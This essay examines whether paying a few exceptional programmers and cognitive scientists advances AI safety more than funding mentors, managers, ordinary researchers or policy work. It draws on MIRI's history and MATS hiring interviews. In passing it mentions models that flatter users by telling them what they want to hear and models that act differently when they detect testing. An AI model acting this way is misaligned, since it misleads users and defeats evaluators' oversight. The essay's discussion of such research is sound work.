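# Does hiring exceptional programmers and cognitive scientists speed up AI safety research more than other spending?

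## What is being claimed and what would count as a test

Technical AI safety is research and engineering to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they do not. It is distinct from AI policy, which works through laws, standards and agreements, and from ordinary AI development, which mostly aims to make systems more capable. Definitions of its scope vary. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe it as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and they include protection against misuse, meaning the deliberate use of AI to do harm. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual catalogue of the field, excludes misuse and covers only the large unintended harms of future systems.

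Since the early 2000s, some researchers and donors have argued that money for AI safety research does the most good when it pays a small number of exceptional programmers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists to do the research full time. The Singularity Institute, the first nonprofit to seek donations for this research, made an early appeal of this kind. Others answer that the main shortage is of mentors, managers, funders, computing power or money. Comparing these views requires some idea of what the exceptional people would do day to day.

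### The work

Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks. Their behaviour comes from a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, not from rules written by developers. Nobody can tell what a system will do next simply by reading those numbers, and most AI safety research starts from that difficulty.

Some researchers work on training methods. In a standard one, people choose which of two model outputs they prefer, and developers use those choices to adjust the model. This works up to a point, but the resulting systems often tell users what they want to hear, as Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal parts and try to explain, in terms a person can follow, which parts produce which behaviour. Evaluation researchers test, for example, whether a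 model can help someone break into a computer network and whether it behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Much of their work is turning an abstract worry into a task that can be scored, according to *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that funds such research. Theorists reason about systems that may not exist yet and try to prove what a given safety method can and cannot guarantee.

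Programmers do most of the hands-on work outside theory. *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, a recruiting essay about the AI company Anthropic, says that experiments on real models need custom software that runs to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines. In *AI safety technical research*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours distinguishes contributors, who carry out such experiments, from research leads, who propose projects and set direction. Contributors need to be very good programmers, while leads program less and need "research taste", roughly a sense of which experiments are worth running. So "hire an exceptional programmer" can mean hiring for either of two rather different roles.

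Debate, a proposed training method, has work for all three professions. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human judge who may know less than either of them picks the winner, and developers train both systems to win. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of choosing a holiday, where one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali side replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. Proponents hope that when both sides argue as well as possible, the argument that convinces the judge is also the true one.

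A mathematician would try to find out when that hope is justified. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists open problems such as how much computing power each side needs for honesty to win, and whether there are questions on which no such contest can guarantee a safe answer. A cognitive scientist would study the judge, since people have limited attention and may trust an answer because of its confident tone. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* proposes experiments on whether ratings improve when raters talk to each other first, or when more confident raters' judgments get more weight. Irving and Askell suggested running whole debates with people in place of the AI systems, which can be done before the technology is ready. A programmer would build the software that trains the debaters and test whether any of this works with an actual model.

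The three professions have not had equal roles in AI development. Voudouris and colleagues say that cognitive science has so far had a limited role in how companies develop leading AI systems, and call this a missed opportunity. That could mean there is a lot of new work for the next cognitive scientist to do, but it could also mean that developers would not use the results.

### One hire against the best other use

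That brilliant people do useful work is hardly in dispute. The claim worth testing is a comparison: take a fixed sum, enough to employ one more exceptional person for some period, and ask whether it moves AI safety further than the same sum in its best other use. Beating a poor use of the money is not enough. The main rivals are:

- more ordinary researchers, who are competent and easier to find;
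- training and mentoring, including the time of senior people who supervise beginners (a large part of what people in the field call field-building);
- staff for funders, above all grantmakers, whose job is to find, judge and shape projects to pay for;
- computing power, and AI agents that carry out research tasks themselves, though *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons why human reviewers may miss their mistakes;
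- prizes, which pay for a result whoever gets it;
- policy work that buys time, for example by delaying riskier systems until safety methods catch up.

"Exceptional" also needs a definition that a donor can apply at the time of hiring. If it means "people whose work turned out to matter enormously", the claim is close to true by definition and doesn't help a donor who has to choose beforehand. Employers do have standards they can apply when hiring. 80,000 Hours quotes Google DeepMind's safety team as interested in research engineers who can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic said they would immediately interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, write a complex new feature for a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one.

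Such tests find strong engineers, but it is less clear whether they find the very few who would be worth several strong engineers. If one promising hire in three turns out to be exceptional, an exceptional researcher costs three salaries, minus the value of the other two hires' work.

### Ten juniors and two mentors

Suppose a research organisation has ten junior researchers, two mentors who can each supervise four of them, and money for twelve junior salaries. Suppose also that a junior without a supervisor produces nothing. (That is too harsh, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) The number of supervised researchers is then the smallest of three figures:

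min(10 juniors, 2 × 4 supervised places, 12 salaries) = 8

Adding an eleventh junior or a thirteenth salary leaves the total at eight researchers. Adding a third mentor raises the supervised places to twelve and the total to ten. Mentoring is the *binding constraint* here, meaning that more of it would raise output now and more of the other inputs would not. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes real organisations with a similar shortage of senior people to supervise junior ones.

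*Marginal value* is what the next dollar or hire adds, as opposed to the average of all the previous ones. Suppose an organisation's first two mentors supervise four junior researchers each, and a third supervises the remaining two. A fourth would add nothing, because there would be no juniors left to supervise. Someone who reasoned from the average would keep hiring mentors well past the point where they were useful, and a donor can make the same mistake with exceptional researchers. Even if a small institute's founders were superb, the donor can infer little from that about its next recruit.

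The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the hire or grant, including what the person would have done instead. Suppose the third mentor used to supervise two juniors at another safety group, who lose their supervision when the mentor moves. The organisation gains two researchers, with no net gain to the field. Or suppose a programmer would produce ten units of useful work in a post where the runner-up would have produced seven. Without the post, the programmer would have done two units of safety work elsewhere. If the runner-up has no other route into safety work, the hire adds 10 − (7 + 2) = 1 unit.

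Real organisations differ from the example because they can move money between uses. The two spare salaries might together pay for a mentor, in which case the organisation could have fixed its shortage all along. When an organisation says it can't find anyone good enough, the problem is sometimes that it can't afford them, and the only way to tell is to see what happens when it offers a higher salary.

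Inputs can also partly substitute for one another. A junior without a mentor learns a bit from colleagues, and a mentor can take on a fifth person by giving everyone less time. More of any input then helps somewhat, so "binding" becomes a matter of degree. Development economists already use the word this way. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* sets out a framework by Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco in which a country's "most binding" constraint is the distortion whose removal is estimated to raise growth the most. People who call AI safety "talent-constrained" or "funding-constrained" are probably ranking constraints in a similar way. The differences in returns may be small, since sensible funders keep moving money towards whatever currently has the highest return, which narrows the gaps.

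How much a brilliant person can do alone also depends on how far one input can replace another. UK AISI's alignment team says in its research agenda that robust evidence that a system is aligned (does what people want) requires advances in experiment, theory and engineering together. If that is right, a remarkable theorist with no engineers to work with would probably add little.

### Papers, solved problems and lower risk

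Progress in AI safety can mean more papers, more solved problems, or a lower risk of catastrophe. The choice of measure favors some kinds of spending over others before anyone looks at the evidence.

Papers are easy to count, and *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, an essay from the Singularity Institute's time, treats them as the first step from money to lower risk. Good papers cost *C* each, and a hundred of them in the right journals would persuade some fraction *R* of researchers to take safety seriously, which lowers the risk. On average, then, a dollar persuades *R*/(100*C*) of researchers. If, for illustration, a paper costs $50,000 and *R* is a tenth, $5 million persuades a tenth of researchers. The essay calls for papers from "lots of different authors" because breadth is part of what persuades, so this measure gives a large group of competent researchers a head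 start over one genius.

Solved problems seem closer to what the advocates of exceptional hires have in mind, but someone has to judge whether a problem is solved. This is fairly straightforward in theoretical work because a proof is right or wrong, although a theorem about idealised debaters may not apply to real ones. It is harder in interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the definition of a successful output remains unsettled, and that researchers often check their methods by whether the results look plausible. A gifted interpretability researcher could produce a decade of admired explanations without anyone being sure how many were correct.

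Most donors are paying to lower risk, which nobody can observe directly. A solution also doesn't lower risk until developers use it. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They describe the science on sexual abuse imagery as comparatively mature, and say progress is limited mainly by a lack of standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove. Of these, only building the safeguards sounds like a job for an exceptional programmer.

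### A faster route to which goal?

Another problem with the phrase "speed up" is that the skills that make AI safer overlap heavily with those that make it more capable. The early Singularity Institute aimed to build Friendly AI, its name for a very capable AI whose goals are good for people. Under that plan, capability and safety were parts of one project, so a faster programmer would speed up work on both.

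Much of the present field is in a different position, because companies are building more capable systems anyway and safety researchers are trying to have their methods ready in time. What matters then is when the methods are ready relative to when the systems that need them arrive. If a hire brings the methods forward by six months but, through the same engineering skill, brings the systems forward by eight, research has sped up but the methods have lost two months relative to the systems. Policy work that delayed the systems by three months and contributed nothing to the methods would have been a better use of the money.

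The overlap is not always a fault. Casper and Mindermann point out that worries about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of AI agents, so progress on reliability and security is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". Whether one welcomes the extra adoption depends on how dangerous one thinks the next systems are. 80,000 Hours recommends the career but names the risk of doing harm as its most important drawback. Hiring can also help by drawing away a programmer who would otherwise have been making AI more capable, though this matters little if the company can easily find a replacement.

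### What a test would look like

The direct test would be an experiment in which a funder chooses some of a set of similar research groups by lottery and gives each of them money for an exceptional hire, whom they must select on evidence available beforehand. The other groups get the same sum for the best other use they can think of. Some years later, judges who don't know how each group was told to spend its money rate what it achieved and how much its work helped make AI more capable. It is hard to imagine anyone running this experiment well. Exceptional candidates are few and tend to have their own ideas about where to work, and the judges would disagree about which problems had been solved, for the reasons above.

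The remaining evidence is indirect. It would favour hiring exceptional people if they far outproduced good ones, if employers could identify them in advance, and if good posts stayed empty even at high salaries. It would count against hiring them if able juniors were waiting for supervisors, if strong projects lacked money, or if ordinary researchers with enough computing power and AI agents were getting the same results. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which gathers what had been published about hiring in the field by late April 2026, finds that in many cases the only available sources are outdated or unreliable. Old evidence is a particular problem here because a constraint no longer holds research back once somebody relieves it. In the example above, a survey from before the third mentor arrived would still suggest that donors should pay for mentors.

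## The case for a small team of exceptional people

The idea of hiring programmers and cognitive scientists began as part of a plan to build AI quickly. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) described how to create a machine smarter than any person by 2010, and preferably by 2005. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, then mainly feared that people would wage war with nanotechnology (tiny machines built atom by atom) and wipe themselves out before AI arrived. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he realised only over the next few years that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality.

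He thought that building such a machine would take "more genius than any single breakthrough in human history". He wrote that the geniuses were more likely to be in cognitive science than in academic AI, because AI researchers were still attached to ideas from the 1950s, when they had needed to believe that very simple programs were intelligent. His case for programmers rested on Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that had shown promise in areas from game-playing to chip design. He concluded from Lenat's papers that the main talent required was a willingness to write every feature the program needed, however much work it took.

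Yudkowsky originally wanted volunteers to write much of the code in the open, as they had with Linux, because he thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget. After the institute's founding, he added a note withdrawing most of this plan. He said he now understood the problem better and that a private research team might manage it with fewer resources. He turned to a small team because he had lowered his estimate of the size of the job, and the case for a small team still depends heavily on that estimate.

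### What the institute asked donors for

The institute began accepting donations in April 2001. Two years later, according to the *Timeline*, Yudkowsky told supporters that it needed an executive director and bright programmers, and mentioned a planned book on rationality that would help attract talent. Emerson (2004) made a fuller appeal in the May issue of the institute's bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, announcing a search for people with "software engineering and cognitive science expertise" to build a Friendly AI and adding that "we need the very best we can find". The team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

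The same bulletin also included an appeal for $10,000 in donations, which larger donors would match, to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary while he worked on the theory of Friendly AI. The institute's policy was not to start a potentially catastrophic project until someone had proved that the result would be good for humanity, so new programmers could not have started building the AI until the theory was further along. Emerson listed gifts totaling only $8,600 for March and April 2004, plus $280 a month from regular donors.

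At that scale, a donor was deciding whether one particular theorist could keep working. Yudkowsky had warned in *The Plan to Singularity* that without funding he would soon be "very part-time", so it was fairly clear that a small gift bought research hours that would otherwise have gone to another job, though this doesn't show that the research was good. A donor in 2004 could accept this without believing anything general about exceptional hires.

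In 2006 Emerson, the institute's executive director, wrote in comments under Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* that the institute wanted to be in a position to "hire and fund extremely gifted researchers". He disliked the lack of both funding and exceptional, well-informed minds working on the problem. The 2007 appeal was much bigger, a $400,000 matching challenge backed by Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) gives the appeal's purpose as a long-term research programme. The part of the appeal reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) covers research, education and outreach. Neither notice mentions programmers or cognitive scientists.

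### The argument and its premises

Taken together, the institute's writings contain an argument with four premises:

- Building a safe AI is a confusing problem, and may not be a large one once somebody understands it.
- Very few people are able to clear up the confusion.
- Those people should work on it full time.
- Science gains more from extra time than from extra scientists.

Yudkowsky explained what he meant by a confusing problem in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which Hallquist (2013) quotes at length in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*. We know why making a star is hard: it would require gathering a vast amount of hydrogen. We call making a mind difficult because we can't think of a plan, though we know only that the problem confuses us. If confusion is the obstacle, extra staff won't remove it. Yudkowsky proposed bringing together bright enough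 researchers and letting them work without having to produce a progress report in two years to please whoever approved the grant.

The case for a small team has a gap, because a problem can be confusing now and still turn out to be enormous once somebody understands it. Members of an AI mailing list argued over much the same point in 2005. Michael Wilson expected the first general AI to be largely the work of "one mad genius", because he thought a design for general AI couldn't be split into parts for people to work on separately. He had tried designing one in a group, and it hadn't worked. Corwin (2005), in *Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, answered with the example of Google. Two graduate students had the founding idea, but other people designed the computer clusters, the file system and the software that made searches fast, and those systems determined much of what the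 company could do later. Corwin didn't think AI needed a whole corporate research centre either, so the two disagreed about whether the core work required one person or a somewhat larger group.

The premise is more plausible for parts of safety theory than for building AI. For example, the institute studied how a system could keep rewriting its own code while keeping the same overall goal. Progress on that question may well come mostly from clearer thinking. But testing whether a real system is safe takes a lot of labour, no matter how well people understand it.

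Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, wrote in the comments under Hallquist's post that first-rate philosophical skill is extremely rare, and that hedge funds, Google and the US National Security Agency don't select for it, partly because they don't know what it looks like. He thought the institute and its allies might therefore attract a surprisingly large share of the best mathematician-philosophers. If he is right, the market underprices this kind of talent, and an exceptional hire would be unusually good value. But if Google can't recognise the skill, it isn't obvious how the institute could, or how a donor could check.

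The premise about full-time work is the least controversial. Yudkowsky's essay *Money: The Unit of Caring* argues that full-time specialists get more done than volunteers, and Yudkowsky had already argued in the 1999 plan that salaries let people work continuously, while volunteers work intermittently. A hundred volunteers who each give one four-hour session a month supply 400 hours, as much as two and a half full-time employees. But if each volunteer spends three of those four hours remembering where they left off, only 100 useful hours remain, which is less than one employee works in a month. The advantage of full-time employees therefore grows as the work gets harder to resume. This is as good a reason to pay a full salary to an ordinary researcher as to an exceptional one.

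The claim about time comes from Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In a passage that Hallquist quotes, Yudkowsky says that science "scales ludicrously poorly with increased numbers of scientists". The number of scientists has grown enormously, yet he saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admits that he has only a very distant grasp of most fields outside his own. His explanations include that discoveries have to come in a certain order and that new ideas have to wait for the previous generation of scientists to die.

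Hallquist agrees that doubling the number of researchers rarely halves the time research takes, but prefers the explanation that problems keep getting harder. The chipmaker Intel seems to have added researchers at about the rate it needed to maintain its usual growth. Both explanations fit the same history, but they have opposite implications for a donor. Suppose a field doubles its scientists every twenty years and progress stays constant. If the problems also become twice as hard every twenty years, all the scientists are contributing, and sacking half of them would halve the rate of progress. If discoveries simply have to be made in sequence, sacking half might change nothing.

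Even if Yudkowsky is right, his premise complicates the case for asking donors to fund another hire. An exceptional researcher is still only one more person, so hiring one helps only if they can take the next necessary step sooner than anyone else would. If an extra decade is worth so much more than extra people, policy work that delays dangerous systems seems like a strong alternative use of the same money.

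### Lone geniuses

Hallquist mainly complains that people habitually give lone geniuses too much credit for scientific and technological progress. In fiction, a single clever character, such as Reed Richards in the *Fantastic Four* comics, does all the important science, and people carry this assumption over to real life. The philosopher Saul Kripke said he often met people who thought Einstein had invented the atom bomb. Einstein supplied an initial piece of theory in 1905, but building the bomb took much more basic science and then the Manhattan Project, which involved more than 100,000 people. Thomas Edison had a laboratory working for him at Menlo Park, and on one view that laboratory was his most important innovation.

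Hallquist also thinks the trend is away from individuals. Scientists share Nobel Prizes much more often than in the early twentieth century, and even the rule that at most three people can share one now seems too strict. The prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists who had predicted the particle decades earlier, but not to the many experimenters who found it. Single-author papers have become rare in science. Hallquist suggests that people make the mistake because, in the small bands in which humans evolved, one person really could be responsible for a major achievement.

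Several of these examples are weak because they concern who gets the credit, which doesn't measure how much slower the work would have gone without the most able person. The Einstein case arguably supports both sides, since one man produced the theory and a huge organisation was needed only later, to build the bomb. Paying a few theorists is sensible if AI safety is where nuclear physics was in 1905, but not if it is where the bomb was in 1942. Hallquist says the head of a typical university laboratory would be much less productive without postdocs, graduate students and paid staff. That is more useful to a donor, because it suggests finding a very good researcher who already has a job and paying for some help.

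Hallquist had donated to the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and did not offer the argument as a reason to stop giving. Muehlhauser's reply in the comments began with "Correct." He doubted that the most likely route to success involved MIRI building most of a Friendly AI itself. He suspected that the easiest way to build AI was to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem", and that the result, which he called Kludge AI, would be very hard to make safe. MIRI hoped to get to Friendly AI first through philosophical insight, or at least to have useful safety research ready when others got close.

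This is a change from 2004. Muehlhauser had accepted that building AI might be a large problem after all, and now applied the claim about confusion only to safety. He also had several reasons for funding technical research that didn't depend on solving the problem. It attracts some of the most able young people in the world, earns attention from academics, and teaches researchers how hard Friendly AI is compared with AI in general. His example of a recruit was Paul Christiano, who came to the field because he enjoyed a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI, spent more than 200 hours talking to the researcher Carl Shulman, and became, in Muehlhauser's view, one of the most useful strategists in the area.

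Muehlhauser's guess about how people would build AI has held up well. The companies with the most capable systems have large staffs and enormous amounts of computing power. MIRI later hired engineers too, including the programmer Edward Kmett in 2018.

### Who would qualify

Muehlhauser (2012), in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, describes the people he wanted as "superhero mathematicians". He says they should be about good enough to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students, because the work would require a lot of new mathematics. They also had to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational and deeply committed to reducing the risk from AI. They needed to be trustworthy because much of the work would be on AI designs that could be dangerous if other people got hold of them, and committed because a hedge fund or Google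 might otherwise hire them away, along with everything they knew.

He admitted that the number of people on Earth who met all the requirements "may be very close to 0", so the institute would have to train some. It would start with people who had mathematical ability, since that seemed harder to change than the other traits, and teach them about AI risk and rationality. From the few who became deeply committed, it would pick the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined, try them out for three months, and then choose the best.

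A commenter estimated that olympiads produce fewer than 500 candidates a year. Suppose they produce 500, a tenth of them become committed to AI safety, a fifth of those are rational enough, and half of the remainder meet every other requirement. That leaves 500 × 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/2 = 5 people a year. If only one in a hundred becomes committed, that falls to one person every two years. These fractions are invented, but they show how much the result depends on commitment, which a mathematics contest does not measure.

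One reader, who had won a medal in a different science olympiad, questioned the emphasis on the math olympiad. The reader had found the questions in their own contest fairly easy, and said two former teammates were studying medicine for the money. Many able people never enter such contests, and a medal may owe a lot to a good teacher or keen parents. Muehlhauser replied that he meant the level of ability, not the medal itself, and asked for better predictors of raw mathematical talent. Someone suggested original research, but others answered that few young people have done any, that most of what they produce is bad, and that the credit for good work may belong to the adviser who chose the problem. A commenter who had helped select students for SPARC, a summer camp, said that contests miss most equally clever people but produce fewer false positives than almost any other early sign.

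That seems a fair defence of contests as an easy first filter. It is less convincing on timing, since another commenter pointed out that someone with only school results would need five to ten more years of study before doing basic research. The reply was that the institute could use those years to interest them in rationality and catastrophic risk.

A more damaging objection was that the plan seemed to surround one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, with mathematicians. A commenter asked who would catch his mistakes, and thought the institute shouldn't build the team at all if it couldn't find a second such thinker. The institute's own premise supports this objection. If the main obstacle is confusion about what the problem is, then a contest with precisely stated problems tests for the wrong skill. The same commenter also saw a conflict among the required traits, because a highly rational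 person would probably be less certain about both altruism and AI risk than the plan demanded.

Much of the plan would have funded things other than research. Besides the training, Muehlhauser wanted a professional bookkeeper, a better website, slides for major donors and an endowment to support core researchers, and he said the institute had found it hard to attract top executives. He called such things boring and "incredibly important". He also argued that working towards the team was worthwhile even if the institute never set it up, because the work would produce a stronger organisation and a supply of able, concerned people. That may be right, but it is an argument for field-building. A donor who gave in 2012 to hire exceptional researchers would largely have paid to look for and train them.

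### Two budgets

A year before that plan, in February 2011, Jasen Murray and others from the institute told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, that the institute couldn't yet use much more money. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost another $15,000 a month. Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* had offered fellows room, board and airfare but no other stipend.

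Karnofsky asked whether the institute would do substantially more if it had substantially more funding. It had no immediate plans to do so. It was still laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, which might cost several million dollars a year once the right groundwork and team were in place. Yudkowsky, whose salary donors had been paying so he could do research, was writing two books on rationality.

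Karnofsky also doubted that the institute had the right people. If its staff had rare insight, he said, they should be able to use it to produce something that would impress outsiders, such as publications, patents or commercial products. The institute answered that it had changed direction several times and that some results could be dangerous to publish. Karnofsky suggested that the staff prove themselves in a harmless area such as speech recognition. His demand was reasonable, because a donor who can't see the results of a secretive team, however exceptional, has to rely on the team's opinion of itself.

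Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) returned to the subject in a conversation that May. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, thought it had enough money for its current work and wanted it to think about how to scale up the search for answers. When someone cited the GiveWell interview during that winter's appeal, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (2011), the reply was that Murray's answers had not represented the institute's positions well and that it had since done much to explain its plans. A year later the institute asked for up to $230,000, half of it from matching donors, to help pay for research (*2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute*, 2012). It may have found more to spend money on by then, but Muehlhauser had said only six months earlier that almost nobody qualified, and $230,000 would have covered little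 of the cost of a team that needed millions.

Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI, had the opposite difficulty. In October 2010 he wrote that he had a design and a team but nothing like enough money, and that he expected to be able to pay only a handful of people for the next two years. He wanted a staff of 33, including ten very good AI programmers, five more programmers to make the software run efficiently across many machines, five people for robotics and five to build a virtual world. The other eight were a system administrator, two testers, a project manager, someone to look after the documentation, a business manager, Goertzel himself and his colleague Cassio Pennachin. At an average of $130,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $4.3 million a year, or $5 million with hardware and an office. He thought five years of this, $25 million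 in all, would probably produce an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the general abilities of a small child, though it might take as few as three years or as many as eight.

Goertzel's forecast was about building AI, and he thought that Friendly AI theory, as the Singularity Institute pursued it, was probably a dead end. One of his readers was glad he lacked the money, because nobody yet knew how to make such a system safe. But the forecast is a rare example of a detailed cost estimate for a small expert team. The ten star AI programmers made up fewer than a third of the people on his list, and the rest were there to make them productive.

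When the five years ended in 2015, Goertzel had neither raised the $25 million nor built the toddler. Since the money never came, this doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, but there are reasons to doubt it. Goertzel had been refining the same design since about 1996 and had employed a 45-person research team between 1998 and 2001. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Hart (2004) sought $80,000 for Goertzel's earlier project, Novamente, to finish a system by the end of 2005 that could talk and act in a simulated world. In 2010, Goertzel estimated that about 40 percent of the design existed in code, and he was still looking for the money to build a toddler in a virtual world.

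## The case for mentors, managers and steady researchers

Dozens of organisations now hire AI safety researchers, and few tell interviewers that they lack brilliant theorists. They mostly want people who can run experiments within an approach someone else has developed, and people who can supervise that work. Muehlhauser's 2012 plan, by contrast, assumed that exceptional researchers were the scarcest resource. The best evidence of what employers need comes from MATS, which pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for about ten weeks and has twice interviewed employers.

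### What employers wanted in 2024

yams, Jones and colleagues (the first is a pen name) conducted 31 interviews for MATS in the winter and spring of 2024, with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts among others. They had set out to check a common claim, that AI safety was mainly short of research leadership. They found it somewhat true, mostly of mid-sized organisations.

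They sorted researchers into three loose types. *Connectors* form new research ideas by linking theory to experiments, and Paul Christiano is one of their examples. *Iterators* run experiments quickly within a known approach and use each result to decide what to try next. *Amplifiers* know enough to follow the research but are at their best managing people and projects, or explaining the work to others. The types blur as people gain experience.

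| Who was hiring or funding | Wanted most | Wanted next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A long backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founder usually supplies the ideas |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | A strong need for managers appears at about 20 staff |
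| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | Connectors | Plenty of able applicants, but too many speculative new agendas |

Few organisations wanted another connector, though most would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas. One interviewee said there were already a lot of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. Universities also wanted iterators most, but rated connectors more highly than the companies and small organisations did.

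Iterators, the steadier type, are also easier to recognise, which helps a donor who has to choose in advance. If two candidates get the same score on a programming test, the one who finished sooner is probably the better iterator. Most interviewees thought several experts had to talk to someone over a period of weeks to tell whether they were a connector.

In the comments, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that managers were the most important role the team was hiring for. One of the study's authors replied with a rough estimate that a manager makes room for five to ten more iterators and deserves credit for about half of what they produce, which makes the manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. On that estimate, an exceptional researcher has to do the work of several colleagues to match a decent manager. But the estimate holds only if the organisation couldn't have hired those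 iterators without the manager and can find them once the manager arrives.

The same commenter thought the study undervalued research engineers, and said that one of the team's major papers would have been impossible without them. The author replied that research engineers are more or less iterators. The AI companies also told yams and colleagues that they had a very high bar for software skill in almost every role. The 2024 interviews are therefore evidence against hiring more theorists, but much weaker evidence against hiring a superb programmer.

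### Too few people to supervise

John Teichman repeated the exercise for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. This time their main complaint was a lack of senior researchers. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, even when there is money for more staff. Organisations without spare supervisors therefore hire only people who can set their own direction and contribute straight away.

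A bad hire takes up supervisors' time, so employers rely heavily on the word of someone they trust who has worked with the candidate. They give little weight to ordinary academic references ("every professor says their students are brilliant"). The shortage of supervisors probably perpetuates itself, since juniors whom nobody has time to supervise are slow to become seniors. A few large organisations could have supervised more people, but internal rules limited their headcount.

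AI tools seem to be making this worse. Teichman's interviewees said that experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors tend to accept it and build software that someone later has to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. So the preference for iterators may not last. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked, but that the companies were now looking for people closer to a mix of connector and iterator.

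Interviewees disagreed about how long training programmes should last. Some wanted to watch candidates for longer than three months, because a shorter project may not distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. Interviewees also suggested practice in large shared codebases, government placements for policy candidates, and a standard form on which mentors would rate each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. The form would cost almost nothing, and if trusted references are what persuades employers, it might help more people get jobs than another round of training would.

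### Thousands of fellows

Training programmes already train a lot of people. Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (May 2026) projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. MATS may be a little less selective. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), written by an applicant who spent 22 hours applying to MATS and did not get a place, puts its acceptance rate at around 5 to 8 percent, partly from hearsay.

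Such rates exaggerate how hard it is to get in somewhere, because people apply to several programmes. The same applicant recommends writing good answers for MATS and reusing them for other programmes. Someone with an independent 3 percent chance at each of ten programmes would have a 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26 percent chance of at least one offer. Real chances aren't independent, since every programme looks for much the same things, but surely fewer capable people are left with nothing than the rejection figures suggest.

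Surprisingly, many fellowships also take fewer people than they have room for. One explanation is that hardly any of the rejected applicants are good enough, which would support the elite view. Another is that the programmes can't tell who is good enough. Zurek leans towards the second, because reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. If that is right, better selection would be the cheapest improvement.

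Supervised newcomers can do interesting work. Fellows in Anthropic's programme studied "subliminal learning". They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and the student developed the same preference. This happened only when both models had the same base model. The result is surprising, but people who win such fellowships are not representative of ordinary researchers. OpenAI has since announced a pilot fellowship, running from September 2026 to February 2027.

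MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10 percent founded organisations. Zurek doubts that other programmes do better and gives reasons to think many do worse, particularly short or remote ones. The 80 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the size of the field, because if 80 percent of 2,000 fellows stayed each year, the field would gain 1,600 people annually.

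### How many people work on AI safety

The most detailed estimate of the field's size is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It counts the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff in technical work and 500 in other work such as policy, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and guessed how many staff each had. The technical list includes 50 people at UK AISI, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

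One reader who works on technical safety at a university said McAleese's method misses people at organisations that don't call their work AI safety, and thought this outweighed any overcounting. Another reader, at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where McAleese had counted 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

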